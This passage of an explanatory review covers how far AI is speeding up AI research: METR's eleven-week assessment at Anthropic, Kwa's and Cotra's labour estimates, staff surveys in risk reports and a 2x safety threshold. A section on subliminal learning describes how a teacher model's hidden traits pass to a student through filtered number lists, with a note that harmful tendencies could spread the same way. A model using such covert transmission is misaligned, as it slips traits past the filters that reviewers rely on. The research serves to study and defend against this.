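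Developers don't usually throw away all their human data, so this experiment is an extreme case. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models did not collapse if each generation trained on the original data plus the output of every generation since. Testing also removes much of the faulty code before training, but it doesn't keep the remaining code varied, because a hundred near-identical solutions can all pass.

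Developers can't always tell which code was written by humans, because many agents leave no trace. Future collections of public code will therefore contain AI-written code that nobody selected for training, and archives from before 2021 may become more valuable as a source of human-written code.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits from a teacher model that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed any list that didn't follow a strict format and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy chose owls more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12% before the training. They got similar results when the teacher model wrote code or step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems.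 Harmful tendencies could pass to the student in the same way.

The numbers probably contain faint statistical patterns that shift a student with the same base model towards the teacher's other behaviour. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The open-weight student in SWE-smith is therefore unlikely to pick up Claude's traits this way, but the effect could matter when a company trains a new version of a model on data from an earlier version with the same base.

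Filtering offers little protection, because the data contains nothing that a reader or a classifier would recognise as a problem. A developer can choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's, or check the teacher's behaviour thoroughly before using its output. The developer also has to test the student afterwards, including on behaviour unrelated to the training task. For example, a model trained only on bug fixes would also need checks on how it answers ordinary questions.

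## Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development

If AI makes researchers three times as productive, models will not necessarily improve three times as fast. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power that an AI assistant cannot supply. They also tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. By one recent calculation, researchers may have to work about ten times as fast to keep progress at twice its old pace.

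### From lines of code to better models

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him, estimated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code means for its research. He used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and Kwa sets it at one half. If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

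Amdahl's law gives a lower figure. If coding takes half the working day, even instant coding can only double output. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives a higher figure because it assumes that extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa argues that other work cannot be a strict limit, because if it were, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code.

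Kwa's argument assumes that the extra code is useful. Researchers may build things they enjoy but that contribute little, such as a visual map of a project's tasks, and AI may use more lines for the same function. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as equivalent human code, a rough figure he takes from METR's early-2025 trial, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain for researchers about twofold. He considers 2.5-fold a reasonable central estimate for the gain from coding agents alone, and AI help with other work would add to that.

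Kwa estimates how much faster researchers speed up the company's progress using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If researchers work 2.83 times as fast with the same computing power, progress is 1.77 times as fast. For progress to be twice as fast, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast. So when Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress, its researchers could already have been working more than twice as fast.

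### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR measured progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. These staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. The benchmark data covered unreleased models, but Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try them.

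METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But a ten-point gain on the index does not correspond to a fixed improvement in practical work, and METR is unsure how closely the scores track ability outside well-specified tasks.

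The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its scores alone may be the better guide.

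*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, someone could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

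A mixture of the two is also possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well. A single jump might come from moving to a larger kind of model and would not repeat every year, while a steeper trend could continue.

Benchmarks are also becoming less informative. Many of Anthropic's are close to saturated, meaning that models already get nearly everything right. A much better model may therefore score only slightly higher, which would tend to hide an acceleration. METR has the same difficulty with its own tests of public models. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

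### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

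An earlier acceleration shows why the cause is hard to identify. Epoch AI found that the best score by any developer on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. At roughly the same time, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, arrived and developers began using more reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace, probably without much help from AI in the research. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after that acceleration, and the recent doubling is relative to an already faster rate.

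Epoch AI also compared four measures of capability, and three showed the earlier acceleration. The fourth, which it built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not. An index that combines different benchmarks could give a different result.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for crediting AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Full publication might not have settled the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

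Bot Mutiny also lists weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment, but it needs companies to keep granting it access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access.

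Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to do the assessment, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The company had reasons to want either answer, since rapid progress may attract investors but also brings it closer to a limit in its own safety policy.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, its researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

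She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in algorithms. A multiplier of 3 makes a training run as effective as one with three times the computing power. Only the multipliers come from researchers' ideas, so if training compute grows at its old pace, all of the extra progress has to come from the multipliers.

Suppose training compute and algorithms each used to provide half a unit of progress a year. Compute still provides half a unit, so doubling total progress to two units a year requires 1.5 from algorithms, three times the old pace. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

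Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that it matters about as much as labour:

pace of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Labour here means the effective work of the research staff, including help from AI.

Cotra then accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. At double speed, a company makes a year's worth of improvements in six months, so it reaches the harder ones sooner. Hiring continues at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the gain from AI may have to be about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

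Cotra compares a tenfold gain in this sense to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many employees is different, because they have to coordinate and some of their work has to wait for someone else's results.

### How far the agreement with staff reports goes

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models. Cotra says that this lines up surprisingly well with her estimate of ten. But the calculation gives very different results across the range of accelerations that METR considers plausible. The table uses her formula, credits AI with the whole acceleration and makes no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find:

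| Pace of progress compared with before | Labour needed if algorithms provided half of earlier progress | Labour needed if they provided two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 25 times | 16 times |

With METR's figure for all developers, 1.4 times, researchers would need to work only about three times as fast. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, the table's figure of 9 would fall to 6.8.

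The result also depends on the weight given to labour. Tripling the pace of discovery takes 9 times as much labour if the weight is one half, 7.4 times as much with Greenblatt's 0.55, and 39 times as much if labour counts for only 0.3 and computing power for 0.7. Nobody has measured these weights well, and a formula that fits small changes may fail when labour grows tenfold and computing power doesn't.

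The staff's figure of 12 times is no more reliable. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and engineers who now build things they would once have skipped may count all of that work as a gain. Cotra's calculation concerns how much sooner results arrive, but someone who directs many agents at once may produce 12 times as much without reaching any single result 12 times sooner. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, the median answer was about 4 times, so either the gain tripled within months or the two figures measure different things.

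Kwa's estimate of 2.5 implies a much smaller acceleration. Under Cotra's formula, algorithms would improve about 1.6 times as fast and models 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is near the bottom of METR's range. Kwa used code from the second quarter and did not count AI's help with other work, so his figure should be lower than one for the autumn. Still, 2.5 and 10 are too far apart for either estimate to be evidence for the other.

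### Staff surveys in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has also used its employees' opinions as evidence about safety. In a February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Anthropic's tests could no longer show this because the model did too well on most of them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the survey could not support that conclusion. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

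Five people first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that it had received only summaries of these conversations, and that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

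The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its introduction called it a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency over time, which could reveal faster progress sooner than people's opinions do.

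METR's more basic objection to the argument was that even if AI cannot replace researchers, it might speed up progress enormously by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people choose the direction. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

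By August, Anthropic had estimated in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic considered that more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

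### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's summary, meeting it requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, caused the acceleration.

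In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it, while the company said in the filing for its share sale only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

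On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement therefore does not confirm that AI has already doubled the pace. The policy lets the company act on expectations, before a doubling appears in its data, but outsiders cannot easily check a forecast about models that only Anthropic has seen.

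Kwa had warned in July that AI could help researchers a great deal before a threshold for overall progress was reached. Under Greenblatt's formula, Anthropic would reach it only when researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast, which Kwa thought basically requires AI to do more than 90% of the coding. More computing power could also speed up research, but this would not count towards the threshold. If computing power grew eightfold over the two years in which researchers became 3.5 times as fast, the formula implies 5.1 times as much progress, with AI's help accounting for only a factor of 2.

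### Computing power as a limit

Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if each improvement in AI speeds up research on the next. Whether that happens depends largely on how far labour can replace computing power.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability. He says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a company may run thousands of experiments to find the improvements that go into one fairly small training run.

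Kaplan's two points change Cotra's result in opposite directions. If four-fifths of past progress came from algorithms, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, which would take about five times the labour. But if experiments depend more on computing power than on labour, the labour needed rises again.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, treat computing power as a strong enough limit to slow the whole field. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI development by AI) by a year. The company in their example uses 64% of its computing power for this research. Under Cotra's formula, cutting that to 15% would slow discoveries only to a little under half their former pace, because labour would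 partly make up for the lost computing power.

Some ideas may be impossible to find without very large experiments. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Researchers who test it only at small scale might discard it. Past progress may also overstate researchers' productivity, because some old ideas became more valuable simply as training runs grew.

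Davidson nevertheless expects this effect to be small. He thinks companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs presumably grow too little in that time to inflate the result much. He is guessing about what companies do internally, so he asks them to publish data that others could use to check.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR had strong evidence that computing power would be sufficient or only saw no sign of a shortage.

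### Tasks without a clear answer

The kind of work that AI does well could also limit the speed-up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but treat it as a question that needs evidence. They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI transforms society, so doubling the rate of progress in laboratories would not double the rate of change in society.

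METR's main figure comes from well-specified tasks, so it cannot show how large the gap is between AI's performance on those tasks and on less clearly defined work. An AI that makes a training program run faster can measure its success within minutes. Choosing which of five research directions should get a month of computing power is harder to practise, because nobody learns what the other four would have produced. If AI improves mainly at the first kind of work, researchers will spend more of their time on the second, and their judgment may limit how fast research advances. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research work in September, with none of it fully autonomous, which is consistent with this.

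Better measurement of models would only partly help. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but warns that it misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could game it. Pretraining loss also cannot show whether a model has become better at choosing experiments.
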